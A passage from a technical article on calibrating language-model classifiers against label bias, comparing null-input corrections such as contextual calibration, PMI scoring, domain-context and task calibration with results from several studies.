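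The third assumption is about gain, or how much the model exaggerates the strength of the evidence. Exaggeration is harmless if the user goes only by the sign of the evidence, but it matters once the user adds the base rate back in. Suppose 80% of messages are routine, so the base rate contributes odds of 4 to 1 for routine. A message that looks urgent, with a true likelihood ratio of 3, still has odds of 4 to 3 for routine. If the model reports a ratio of 9 instead, the odds become 4 to 9, the answer changes to urgent, and overall accuracy falls from 80% to 75%.

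Modern neural networks often violate this assumption. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that correcting a network's confidence before re-estimating the base rate outperformed two rival methods that do not require well-calibrated probabilities. It also proved that the quantity EM maximises is concave, so there are no lower peaks where EM could stop short of the maximum. However, in their twenty-year retrospective, *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning*, Saerens and Decaestecker (2022) warn that EM sometimes adjusts too far or gets stuck assigning every case to one class.

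The evidence for language models is mixed. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* reports that EM's estimates of the true base rate were extremely unstable and left accuracy well below the uncorrected model's. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, had modest success with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over options the user supplies. Jev has no known training base rate for a new task, so they used its average output on a sample of unlabelled inputs as the starting point. When they changed the mix of classes, EM reduced the gap between Jev's confidence and its accuracy by 2.7 and 1.8 percentage points on two datasets and made no significant difference on three others. Recalibrating with labelled data helped far more. Reweighting also can't raise a probability of zero, and Jev gave the correct answer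 a probability of exactly zero on 0.4% to 7% of test examples, depending on the dataset.

Iqbal and colleagues also compared the models' average outputs with the true class frequencies. The two were close on a dataset of requests to a digital assistant but far apart on financial sentiment and hate speech. A lopsided average may therefore reflect either the population or the model. *Learning What the True Labels Would Teach* (2026) offers a way to distinguish the two for image classifiers. It first forces the predictions to be balanced across classes, then re-estimates the class shares from the images. Because the starting point is even, any imbalance that returns must come from the images. If it resembles the original imbalance, the method keeps it. The message example works the same way, since EM started from an even split and reached 90% using only the messages.

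### Scoring whole answers

The same arithmetic applies when the answers are phrases. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the question "A human wants to submerge himself in water, what should he use?" with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". The right option, "Whirlpool bath", is an unusual phrase. A language model divides its probability among all possible wordings, so most of the probability for the right idea goes to "Bathtub", which is not an option.

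Their remedy divides the probability of each answer after the question by its probability after a short generic text, such as "? the answer is:". The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between question and answer, which measures how much more probable the question makes the answer. They use the generic text because the models' estimates of an answer's probability without any context varied wildly.

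To see why this helps, split the probability of a phrase into the probability of the idea and the share of that idea's probability that goes to this wording:

p(phrase | question) = p(idea | question) × share of the wording

p(phrase | lead-in) = p(idea | lead-in) × share of the wording

If a phrase gets the same share of its idea's probability in both contexts, dividing one score by the other cancels that share. In an invented example, the idea of a bath has a probability of 0.5 after the question, and "Whirlpool bath" gets 1% of that. The idea of a puddle has a probability of 0.02, and "Puddle" gets 90% of that. The raw scores are 0.005 and 0.018, so "Puddle" scores higher. If the two ideas have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0005 after the lead-in alone, the ratios are 500 and 40, so "Whirlpool bath" scores higher after the correction.

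However, the division removes the effect of how common the idea is, as well as the effect of its wording. It leaves p(idea | question) / p(idea | lead-in). Removing a correct prior from the message classifier causes the same loss.

On the largest GPT-3 model, the PMI score was best or tied for best on 10 of 16 test sets. It raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath question, from 61.0% to 66.7%. To check that competition between wordings was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in a dataset about causes and effects. They asked which reason makes "the bar closed" more probable, instead of which reason is more probable after "The bar closed because". The models then score the same words each time, so no wordings compete. If competition had been holding back raw scoring, this change should have raised its accuracy. Accuracy rose for four of eight models, stayed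 the same for one and fell for three, which is weak support for the explanation.

PMI did worse than raw probability on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, where the largest model's accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues noticed that many correct answers there are stock phrases, so a common answer is more likely to be right. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a passage, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.5%. A machine wrote HellaSwag's wrong options, and PMI discards the clue that many of them are odd even without the passage.

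Long answers cause another problem because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the difference between real and null contexts tends to grow with length. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, found that dividing by null probabilities made a Llama model choose long labels whatever the input. Its macro-F1 over eight datasets, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 54.2 to 15.4. When they averaged the probabilities per token (the geometric mean) before dividing, macro-F1 rose to 63.5.

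Kumar arrived at the same subtraction as Holtzman and colleagues by a different route, as a way to remove any preference among answers that exists without the question. Kumar's method, answer-level calibration, then weakens the subtraction by a factor between 0 and 1:

score = log p(answer | question) − g × log p(answer | neutral text)

The factor g measures how similar the model's next-token probabilities are after the question and after the neutral text. If they are identical, g is 1 and every answer scores zero. The less similar they are, the less the method subtracts, on the theory that an informative question weakens the effect of the model's built-in preferences. This scaling addresses the third of the five conditions, that the offset must not change with the signal, but the similarity only roughly indicates the offset's size.

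With GPT2-XL, full subtraction raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 37.2% to 47.9%, and scaled subtraction raised it to 49.7%. The results were very different on PIQA, which offers two answers to each question about an everyday physical task. On 65% of its questions, the model assigned the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one when the question was left out.

| GPT2-XL on PIQA | All 1,838 questions | More probable answer correct (1,195) | Less probable answer correct (643) |
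|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70.7% | 94.3% | 26.8% |
| Full subtraction | 60.0% | 54.2% | 70.6% |
| Scaled subtraction | 70.8% | 81.0% | 51.8% |

As with the 90/10 messages, full subtraction produced large gains on the rarer kind of question and larger losses on the common kind. Scaling the subtraction kept much of the gain without lowering overall accuracy.

Kumar regards the 65% as a flaw in the dataset because a model can exploit it without understanding the question. That is a good reason to subtract the null response when testing comprehension. Someone who only wants the right answer would do better to keep the preference, as long as future questions are skewed the same way.

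## Correcting a text classifier with a null input

Contextual calibration costs three extra runs of the model per prompt and needs no labelled data. The procedure that Zhao and colleagues used for classification has five steps:

1. Write the prompt, with its instructions, its worked examples and a slot for the text to classify, and do not change it afterwards.
2. Fill the slot with "N/A", then with the word "MASK" in square brackets, then with nothing at all. Record every label's probability each time.
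3. Average the three probabilities for each label.
4. Run each real input through the same prompt and divide each label's probability by that label's average.
5. Choose the label with the largest result.

In matrix notation, step 4 multiplies the vector of label probabilities by a diagonal matrix W, whose entries are 1 / p_null for each label. The general formula that Zhao and colleagues start from also applies a softmax to the product. Softmax keeps the order of its inputs, so the chosen label stays the same, but it distorts the probabilities. Suppose the null average for Positive is 0.618 and the model gives a review a Positive probability of 0.99. Rescaling the two quotients to add up to 1 gives Positive 0.98, while softmax gives 0.83, and no review could score higher than 0.83. Rescaling is therefore better when the corrected probabilities are needed as well as the label.

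### When to measure again

The user must repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new prompt or model, even if only the label words change. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) tests models on categories that have a natural order. It lists the labels forwards in one prompt and backwards in another, and makes a separate null call for each.

*RBCorr* tested reusing a correction in a new setting instead of measuring it again. A reused correction counted as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. Only 10.4% succeeded when moved to another prompt format, and the same share succeeded when moved to another model in the same family. The share was 21.9% for corrections moved to another dataset with the same type of question. The corrections came from 500 labelled questions instead of a null input, so imprecise measurement is unlikely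 to explain the failures.

Some systems pick new examples for every input, so the prompt keeps changing. Doing three null runs for each real one would quadruple the number of runs. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) warns that estimating the model's prior separately for each query can take too much computation to be practical, though ignoring the changes in the prompt may reduce accuracy.

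### Results on GPT-3

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-3 at three sizes (2.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters) and the older GPT-2. They used six classification datasets, one of fact retrieval and four tasks of extracting details such as an airline's name from a sentence. Prompts held zero, one, four or eight examples, and they repeated each few-shot test with five random sets of examples. These are some of the classification results for the largest model:

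| Dataset | Examples in prompt | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 news topics) | 0 | 43.9% | 73.9% |
| AG News | 4 | 61.0% | 85.9% |
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 0 | 22.0% | 59.7% |
| TREC (6 types of question) | 1 | 57.7% | 75.7% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 8 | 95.6% | 95.3% |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 0 | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| RTE | 8 | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The headline gain of 30 points was on AG News without examples. The gain on DBPedia in the table is larger, at 37.7 points. The correction also made accuracy depend less on which examples the prompt contained. With four examples on AG News, the standard deviation of accuracy across the five sets fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. Without examples, the corrected 2.7-billion-parameter model beat the uncorrected 175-billion-parameter one on AG News by 19.3 points.

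The correction did little in two situations. On film reviews with eight examples, GPT-3 was already right more than 95% of the time, so there were few errors to fix. On RTE, its accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and moving the cut-off between two classes won't help much if the model can barely tell them apart.

The correction could also greatly reduce accuracy. When the prompt had no examples, it lowered GPT-2's accuracy on CB, a dataset with three labels, from 44.6% to 17.9%. Random guessing would score about 33%, so the correction had probably switched many inputs to a label that was seldom right. With four or eight examples, it raised GPT-2's accuracy on CB by about 15 points.

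To see how much a better reference response could help, Zhao and colleagues used labelled data to search for the best possible diagonal W. Contextual calibration came surprisingly close to it, which suggests that the null strings provided most of the benefit possible from a correction of this form. But they ran this comparison only on AG News, the dataset they had used to choose their three null strings. Its four classes are also equally common, so the assumption of an even split was correct there. We can therefore infer little about tasks where some classes are much more common than others.

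### Results on instruction-tuned models

The original GPT-3 only continued text. Developers now usually train a model further on instructions and good responses to them, which is called instruction tuning. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) tested contextual calibration on both kinds of model and on far more tasks. They ran ten models on 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks from a public collection: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B, and Falcon 7B and 40B.

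They also measured bias directly, because accuracy can rise while much of the bias remains. Their first metric, the bias score, uses the model's probabilities on 32 real examples that they kept aside for this purpose. They average the probabilities over the examples of each true label, then average those averages, so that a common label counts no more than a rare one. The score is half the total distance between the result, p̄, and an even split over the K labels:

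bias score = ½ × Σ | p̄(label) − 1/K |

Their second metric is the relative standard deviation (RSD) of the accuracies for each class. It measures how far these accuracies spread around the overall accuracy, as a fraction of the overall accuracy:

RSD = √( (1/K) × Σ (accuracy on class − overall accuracy)² ) / overall accuracy

A model can have a low bias score but a high RSD. For example, if a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 on every input of a balanced yes/no task, its bias score is only 0.05. But it answers "yes" every time, so its accuracy is 100% on the "yes" class and 0% on the "no" class, which gives an RSD of 1.

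Neither metric distinguishes an error from a correct prior. In the earlier example of 900 routine and 100 urgent messages, the raw model has a bias score of 0.36 and an RSD of 0.71. The corrected model has a perfect score of zero on both, although its accuracy is 15 percentage points lower. The metrics suit someone who wants the classes treated equally, or who doesn't trust the mix of classes in the test data.

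By these measures, Reif and Schwartz found a lot of bias. With two examples or none, every Llama-2 model had an RSD of at least 0.6, and the base versions were around 0.9. Eight examples reduced it to about 0.4, and adding more hardly helped. Bias also depended heavily on which examples they used. For the base Llama-2 7B, they compared five random sets of eight examples on each task. The RSD averaged 0.35 across tasks with the least biased set for each, and 1.10 with the most biased. The mix of labels among the examples mattered less than the work on GPT-3 might suggest. In tasks with two labels, a split of six to two was hardly worse than four to four.

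Contextual calibration improved performance on these tasks little or not at all, and it often reduced the performance of the instruction-tuned models. It substantially worsened both measures of bias in those models and sometimes worsened them in base models too.

Reif and Schwartz suspect that the null strings are the problem. Instruction tuning uses carefully written inputs, and a bare "N/A" is unlike any of them, so the model's response to it may not reflect how it handles normal text.

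They tried building the reference response from more natural text, the worked examples already in the prompt. Their method, leave-one-out calibration, removes one example, puts its text in the input slot without its label, and records the model's probabilities. It repeats this for every example, averages the results within each label and then across labels, and divides by that average as before. With 8 or 16 examples, this beat contextual calibration by a wide margin and greatly improved the instruction-tuned models. The result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the new method also uses the examples' labels to balance the average, which isn't possible with null strings.

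Another possible cause is that on some tasks a null input has a right answer. The 279 tasks include 25 on detecting toxic language. If the question is whether a comment is toxic and the comment is "N/A", the right answer is "no", and a good model should be confident of it. Suppose it gives "no" a probability of 98%. Dividing by the null-input probabilities then multiplies the odds of "yes" by 49, so a harmless comment that the model rates 95% "no", or 19 to 1, is labeled toxic. This is conjecture, but it would help explain why the harm is greater after instruction tuning, because the correction is larger when the response to the null input is more confident. Reif and Schwartz found that instruction-tuned models often had higher bias scores than their base versions despite being more accurate, and they take this as a sign of more confident predictions.

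*RBCorr* reports better results with the newer Llama 3.1 8B. On six balanced datasets of yes/no and entailment questions, contextual calibration raised the base model's average accuracy from 62.7% to 72.3%, and the instruction-tuned model's from 73.3% to 75.3%. The tuned model's bias, measured by comparing its mix of answers with the true mix, fell slightly in all six tests. So instruction tuning does not always make the correction harmful, but here it made the gain much smaller. On four-option exams, the correction lowered the base model's accuracy by 9.5 to 14 points.

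Neither study covers very large models. Reif and Schwartz stopped at 40 billion parameters and used only English tasks. A null correction may also fail on a base model. Guo and Yuan tested 45 cases of label collapse, where a model gives nearly the same answer to every input. Contextual calibration restored balance in only 16 of them, while subtracting the average over real inputs restored it in all 45.

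### Labels of more than one token

The procedure so far assumes that each label is a single token. Real labels are often longer, such as "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate" in a dataset of banking queries. Earlier implementations often used only the first token, which cannot distinguish "very positive" from "very negative", or replaced longer labels with single words like "great" and "terrible".

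Using the whole label introduces what Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call label length bias. The probability of a label is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each extra token lowers it. Taking the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product for a label of n tokens, removes that penalty but favors labels whose later tokens are easy to predict. For example, once a model has produced "Business &", the token "Finance" is almost certain, which raises the label's mean. In their test on ten topics, Llama 3.1 8B chose "Business & Finance" far too often with this scoring.

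Dividing by the null response without taking the root favours long labels. Suppose that every token is 1.5 times as probable after a real input as after "N/A", because any answer follows real text more naturally. A one-token label then gets a quotient of 1.5 and a ten-token label gets 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, even though the input favours neither.

Their remedy, normalized contextual calibration, does both in order:

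score = ⁿ√p(label | input) / ⁿ√p(label | null input)

In the example above, both labels now score 1.5. The null figure is an average over five strings: the three from Zhao and colleagues, plus a single space and "Lorem ipsum".

They demonstrate the effect with a review saying that a product had changed the writer's life for the better. The correct label was "very positive". As a trap, they added the long opening sentence of *A Tale of Two Cities* as an extra label. Llama 3.1 8B knows that sentence well, so after the first few words every token is highly predictable. The table leaves out three other labels, none of which exceeded 0.01:

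| | "very positive" | "positive" | Dickens's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 0.13 | 0.86 | almost 0 |
| Geometric mean only | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Division only | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.99 |
| Both | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

With five examples in the prompt, the combined method beat the next best one by 6.9 to 8.8 points of macro-F1 across eight datasets and five models. The problem persisted even in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B.

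The method did worse than raw probabilities on two datasets with few labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, macro-F1 fell from 83.8 to 78.0 on AG News and from 42.3 to 38.2 on SST-5, whose labels rate films on five levels. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that five examples already show the model every label in these datasets, so there is little bias left to correct. If so, the correction should help without the examples. It did for all five models on SST-5 but for only three on AG News, so the explanation accounts for most of the losses but perhaps not all.

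Long labels also make the method harder to use on commercial models. The method needs the probability of every token in every label, but services that provide probabilities at all often list only the 20 most likely tokens.

### Changing the model instead of its output

Dividing the output leaves the model unchanged. *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models* (He, Long and Roy, 2024) instead trains the model to give more even answers to null inputs, a method it calls null-input prompting. The main tests use RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter model that fills in a blank in a text instead of continuing it.

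First they had GPT-4 write 1,000 null inputs, ranging from strings of symbols to sentences such as "A message without purpose." They kept the 800 that were most likely, according to another model, to be followed by the answer phrase. A typical prompt is "An empty sentence. It is about", followed by a blank for the label.

The training penalises uneven answers. The penalty for a set of label probabilities P is its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the even split U:

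KL(U ‖ P) = Σ (1/K) × log( (1/K) / P(label) )

This is zero for an even split. With two labels it is 0.03 for a split of 62 to 38 and 0.51 for 90 to 10. The full loss for a batch of N null inputs has two parts:

loss = (1/N) × Σ KL(U ‖ P_i) + KL(U ‖ P̄)

Here P_i is the model's answer to null input i and P̄ is the average answer over the batch. If the model answers 90 to 10 on one null input and 10 to 90 on another, the average is even and the second part is zero, but the first part is still 0.51. He and colleagues therefore ask for more than contextual calibration, which only evens out the average. The second part puts extra weight on any bias that the null inputs share.

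To reduce the loss, He and colleagues change only the model's bias parameters, which are constants that a network's layers add to their results. These constants make up about 0.1% of RoBERTa's parameters and have no particular connection to label bias. Since they already work as offsets inside the network, the researchers reasoned that adjusting them could cancel label bias while leaving the rest of the model's knowledge intact.

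Training has to stop early because the loss never rewards a model for responding to real text. A model that split its probability evenly between the classes for every input would have a loss of zero and be useless. Without labelled data, He and colleagues stop after one update on a single batch of 32 null inputs. When they have a few labelled examples, they also keep the version that scores best on those. They chose one batch after tracking accuracy on the full test sets, so the choice of when to stop relied on labels even though the method itself needs none. Accuracy rose over the first batch or first few batches, then fell and became erratic.

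These are the average scores over eight datasets, in accuracy for five and weighted F1 for three. The few-shot and fine-tuned versions had 16 labelled examples per class:

| RoBERTa-large | No correction | Output divided | Bias parameters updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labelled data | 44.3 | 51.1 | 54.0 |
| Examples in the prompt | 55.5 | 60.2 | 64.6 |
| Fine-tuned | 77.1 | 74.8 | 79.3 |
| Fine-tuned, with examples in the prompt | 78.1 | 75.1 | 80.0 |

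The comparison is not quite even, because the results in the middle column come from dividing by the response to hand-written strings suited to each task, not to the null inputs used in training. Some of the difference may come from the choice of strings. The fall after fine-tuning is still informative. Fine-tuning on labelled examples has already moved the model's zero point towards the right place, so any preference that remains on a null input may no longer be an error.

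The single update corrects only part of the model's bias. On a dataset of objective and subjective sentences, the update reduced the variance of the label probabilities on null inputs from 0.195 to 0.112, still well above zero. On SST-5, the variance stayed at 0.011, but accuracy rose from 31.5% to 37.5%. That gain can't come from more even answers to null inputs, so the update must also have changed how the model handles real text.

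With two labels, dividing by the response to the null input only moves the cut-off between them, so the worst it can do is misplace that cut-off. The user can also weaken or undo the correction at any time. Updating the weights can change how the inputs are ranked, for better or worse, and affects everything else the model does. It also requires a separate set of parameters for each task, and a copy of the old ones if the user wants to reverse the change.

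He and colleagues checked for such side effects in RoBERTa and found them small. A model adjusted for one task lost at most 2% on the others and improved on some related ones. They also measured pseudo-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts missing words better. On one set of Wikipedia text, it was 6.19 before the update and between 6.16 and 6.24 afterwards, depending on the task. Updating all the parameters instead raised it to as much as 6.39. The average score without labelled data was also lower, at 51.9 compared with 54.0.

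That safeguard is not available for models without bias parameters, such as Llama-2. He and colleagues therefore had to update all the parameters in its 7-billion-parameter version. Its average score rose from 44.0 to 50.6 without examples and from 54.6 to 62.0 with two, but the checks on other tasks and on word prediction covered only RoBERTa.

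## Choosing an input that carries no content

Contextual calibration needs an input that provides no evidence for one answer over another, but no particular string is guaranteed to meet this requirement. The user's choice of string can change accuracy by 10 points.

### Fixed strings and gibberish

Zhao and colleagues compared eight strings on two tasks: sorting film reviews after one worked example, and sorting news stories by topic with no examples.

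| Null input | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.5% | 48.5% |
| "the" | 69.1% | 59.0% |
| Empty string | 72.9% | 64.7% |
| "N/A" | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| "MASK" in square brackets | 74.5% | 63.8% |
| "abc" | 77.5% | 57.3% |
| "nfjkhdvy84tr9bpuirvwe" | 78.4% | 65.5% |
| "dasjhasjkdhjskdhds" | 79.3% | 64.5% |
| "the man." | 79.4% | 62.0% |
| Average of "N/A", "MASK" and the empty string | 79.0% | 66.5% |

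Correcting with any of the strings beat no correction on both tasks, but the differences between strings were large and hard to predict. "the man." was the best single string on film reviews, 10.3 points ahead of "the", but ranked only sixth of eight on news. "abc" beat "N/A" by 3.3 points on reviews and lost to it by 7.2 on news. A string's success on one task is therefore weak evidence that it will suit another.

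The two gibberish strings did well on both tasks. This is possibly because a random run of letters, unlike "N/A", has no conventional meaning, but two tasks are too few to be sure.

On film reviews, the three strings scored between 72.9% and 74.5% separately, but their average scored 79.0%. With two labels, the averaged cut-off always lies between the lowest and highest of the three separate ones, so the separate cut-offs probably erred in different directions, or on different prompts, and their errors partly cancelled. The gain on news was smaller, and Zhao and colleagues had picked this combination because it did best there. He and colleagues took the same idea much further, using 800 null inputs for training.

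### Random words

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, investigated why fixed strings fail. They used 24 classification datasets and two models, GPT-3 and the open 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

In tests with GPT-J, "N/A" was not neutral on sentiment tasks. After correction with "N/A", the model's answers on three balanced sets of reviews leaned slightly towards positive, and a longer run of "N/A" strengthened the lean. Because the correction divides by the null probabilities, this implies that GPT-J gave "positive" too little probability on "N/A", much as it would for a mildly unfavourable review. Random English words did not produce this lean, and across all 24 datasets even a single random word worked better on average as the null input than "N/A".

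The length of the null input also matters. Adding random words generally improved results, up to the average length of a text in the dataset. Fei and colleagues found that long null inputs worked better for the longest tenth of the texts, and short ones for the shortest tenth.

Random English words still don't reveal bias triggered by the vocabulary of the task's own texts. On a set of tweets labeled "neutral" or "hate", GPT-J favored neither label when the input was random English words. When the input was randomly ordered words from the tweets themselves, the probability of "hate" rose to 0.95. The two classes were nearly balanced in the dataset, so most of that preference was bias.

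Fei and colleagues call this domain-label bias, meaning a preference that comes from the vocabulary of the task. They distinguish it from a preference for the label word itself and from the effects of the prompt. To measure it, they compare the label probabilities on random English words with those on random words from the task:

domain-label bias = ½ × Σ | p(label | English words) − p(label | task's words) |

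For the hate-speech tweets this comes to about 0.45, where zero means no difference. Detection tasks, such as detecting hate or irony, had the highest values. Among sentiment tasks, film reviews had low values, but financial statements and poems had much higher ones. On the datasets with the most domain-label bias, GPT-J rarely beat random guessing, whichever examples the prompt contained.

Their remedy, domain-context calibration, builds the null input from the task's own words:

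1. Collect the words from a set of unlabelled texts. About 50 texts are enough.
2. Draw words at random until there are as many as in an average text.
3. Make 20 such texts and use them in place of the three fixed strings in contextual calibration.

This needs 20 extra runs per prompt instead of three, but still no labels. The table gives the average macro-F1 on three sets of tweets, labelled for hate, irony and offensive language:

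| Model | Examples in prompt | No correction | "N/A" | Task's own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0 | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J | 8 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3 | 0 | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3 | 8 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |

A macro-F1 of 30.9 is about what a classifier would get by giving every tweet the same label. A likely cause is that a null input can have a right answer, as suggested earlier for toxic comments. "N/A" contains nothing hateful, ironic or offensive, so the right answer here is "neutral".

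Across all 24 datasets, with eight examples in the prompt, GPT-J's macro-F1 averaged 48.9 without correction, 50.1 with "N/A" and 59.1 with the task's own words. But on CB, which asks whether one text follows from another, using the task's own words lowered GPT-3's score from 53.7 to 51.1. Fei and colleagues report only macro-F1, which can hide a loss of accuracy when one class is rare.

Another way to avoid domain-label bias is to rename the labels. When Fei and colleagues replaced "neutral" and "hate" with "X" and "Y", it made little difference whether the random words came from the tweets or from English at large, so the bias must come from associations between the tweets' vocabulary and the word "hate". However, the meaningful labels gave the best results once the team had corrected for the bias, so those associations also seem to help the model with the task.

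The evidence on instruction-tuned models is mixed. On the same three sets of tweets, with instructions in the prompt, using the task's own words as the null input raised the macro-F1 of text-davinci-002, an early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, from 64.1 to 68.1, while "N/A" lowered it to 56.7. Across the 279 tasks that Reif and Schwartz used, random task words helped substantially when the prompt had few or no examples, but mostly failed to help instruction-tuned models given eight or more. Fei and colleagues had chosen the tweets for their high domain-label bias, so a smaller benefit on ordinary tasks is not surprising.

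### When the task compares two texts

A null input can acquire meaning when the prompt has two slots. Each example in the QNLI dataset pairs a question with a sentence, and the label is "entailment" if the sentence contains the answer. Putting "N/A" in both slots makes the two texts identical. Zhou and colleagues observed that this prompt biases the model towards "entailment" and suggest that the model treats the second "N/A" as following from the first.

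Dividing by that response would push real pairs away from "entailment", including those whose sentence does contain the answer.

Zhou and colleagues tested the small and large versions of PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model, with one example per class in the prompt. MNLI is another entailment dataset, and QQP contains pairs of questions labeled by whether they are duplicates.

| Dataset and model | No correction | "N/A" | Task's own words |
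|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, PaLM 2-S | 81.2% | 56.9% | 65.6% |
| QNLI, PaLM 2-L | 64.7% | 69.7% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, PaLM 2-S | 68.5% | 60.1% | 63.5% |
| MNLI, PaLM 2-L | 72.8% | 79.5% | 71.5% |
| QQP, PaLM 2-S | 63.9% | 65.6% | 53.9% |
| QQP, PaLM 2-L | 82.6% | 81.2% | 78.3% |

The fall from 81.2% to 56.9% on QNLI is severe, since guessing gets about half the answers right. But identical text cannot be the whole explanation. Identical text should do the most damage on QQP, because a question is by definition a duplicate of itself, yet "N/A" changed accuracy there by less than two points in either direction. "N/A" also raised the larger model's accuracy on QNLI. Zhou and colleagues describe the corrected QNLI predictions as biased towards entailment, but dividing by a null response that favours entailment should bias them away from it.

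Filling the two slots with different random words from the task avoids the problem of identical text, but this also failed on QNLI with the smaller model. Zhou and colleagues suspect the model picks up accidental relations between the two strings of words.

Other models do not always show the failure. In *RBCorr*'s tests of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, fixed strings raised accuracy by 11.7 points on SNLI, a dataset much like MNLI, and by 8.7 points on MNLI. On MNLI, though, they did not bring the model's mix of answers closer to the true mix. These results support trying a fixed string on text pairs, but only with some labelled pairs to check the result.

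### Removing one part of the input

In 2025, Li, Luo and colleagues, in *Task Calibration*, proposed replacing the artificial null with real text that has a part missing. In an entailment task, the text that might support a claim is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. A model that answers from the hypothesis alone, without using the premise, is not doing the task. For each pair, they run the model on both texts, on the premise alone and on the hypothesis alone, and give each label this score:

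score = p(label | both) × log( p(label | both)² / ( p(label | premise) × p(label | hypothesis) ) )

With two labels, comparing the logarithms alone would be the same as subtracting a reference response, namely the average of the log-odds on the two partial inputs. The factor in front of the logarithm changes the answer only in some cases where the partial inputs disagree, and then it favours the model's original answer. Here is an invented example:

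| | Entailment | Not entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Both texts | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Premise only | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Hypothesis only | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Score | −0.07 | 0.24 |

The model favours entailment when it has both texts, but on average it favours entailment more strongly when it has only one. Combining the texts therefore makes the model favour entailment less, so the correction changes the label.

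Li and colleagues tested this without examples in the prompt on two small instruction-tuned models, Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini. The 13 datasets all involve two texts. The scores are mostly accuracies:

| | No correction | Fixed strings | Task's own words | Partial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, average of 13 | 60.4 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 66.3 |
| Mistral 7B, QNLI | 74.8 | 75.8 | 72.4 | 77.8 |
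| Phi-3-mini, average of 13 | 57.3 | 52.6 | 60.1 | 67.1 |
| Phi-3-mini, QNLI | 72.7 | 71.4 | 66.2 | 78.5 |
| Phi-3-mini, MNLI | 58.9 | 36.6 | 66.8 | 59.9 |

Partial inputs were the only null inputs in these tests to improve on the uncorrected model in all 26 comparisons, but they were not always the best choice, as the last row shows. They also require two extra runs for every input, so 10,000 pairs need 20,000 extra runs, compared with 20 for random words.

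The correction also does more damage than the net gains suggest. Li and colleagues report that it fixed 61% of the original errors on QNLI. Those fixes alone would have raised each model's accuracy by at least 15 points, but the actual gains were only 3.0 and 5.8 points. So the correction must also have turned right answers into wrong ones on more than 10% of the pairs.

The evidence that the models rely on one text is weaker than it looks. On SciTail, a set of science questions, over 90% of Mistral's wrong answers matched the answers it gave when shown only the hypothesis. But if a model outputs "entailment" for nearly every hypothesis shown alone, nearly every wrong "entailment" will match, whether or not the hypothesis caused the error.

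A deeper problem is that a partial input, like "N/A" on the tweets, has a right answer. Li and colleagues say that a model should answer "not entailment" when either text is missing. A model might do so with 98% confidence in both cases and, given a real pair, correctly give "not entailment" a probability of 0.90. The corrected scores are then 0.32 for "entailment" and −0.15 for "not entailment", so the correction introduces an error. The method works on these two models because they often answer "entailment" when a text is missing, but it could harm a model that handles missing text properly.

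One of Li and colleagues' examples shows a mild version of this. A sentence states that parts of the Sunnyside neighbourhood lie within the city of Fresno, and the question asks where in Fresno it is located. The correct response is that the sentence does not contain the answer. Phi-3-mini responded correctly when given either the sentence or the question alone, but incorrectly when given both. Subtracting the two correct responses could only push the answer further in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues put such cases at about 5% of the original errors.

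As with Kumar's PIQA questions, whether to subtract the preference depends on the user's purpose. If a hypothesis states a well-known fact, a model may favour "entailment" because it knows the fact. That knowledge is a distraction only if the user is asking whether the premise supports the hypothesis. Li and colleagues left out datasets that test prior knowledge for this reason.

For fact retrieval, Zhao and colleagues used a partial input that replaced only the subject of the sentence, as in "N/A was born in", so that the reference response reflects which birthplaces the model names regardless of the person. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes a version for shortcuts, features that sway a model but should not affect the answer, such as an opinion stated in the prompt. "N/A" contains no opinion, so the response to it cannot be used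 to measure how far an opinion sways the model. The paper instead uses a separate null input for each opinion, which keeps the opinion and drops the rest of the prompt.

### How close the null should be to a real input

Making the null input more like a real one helps keep the offset the same in both, but it also adds more of the signal that the null should lack. Chemists face the same problem when they look for a sample blank.

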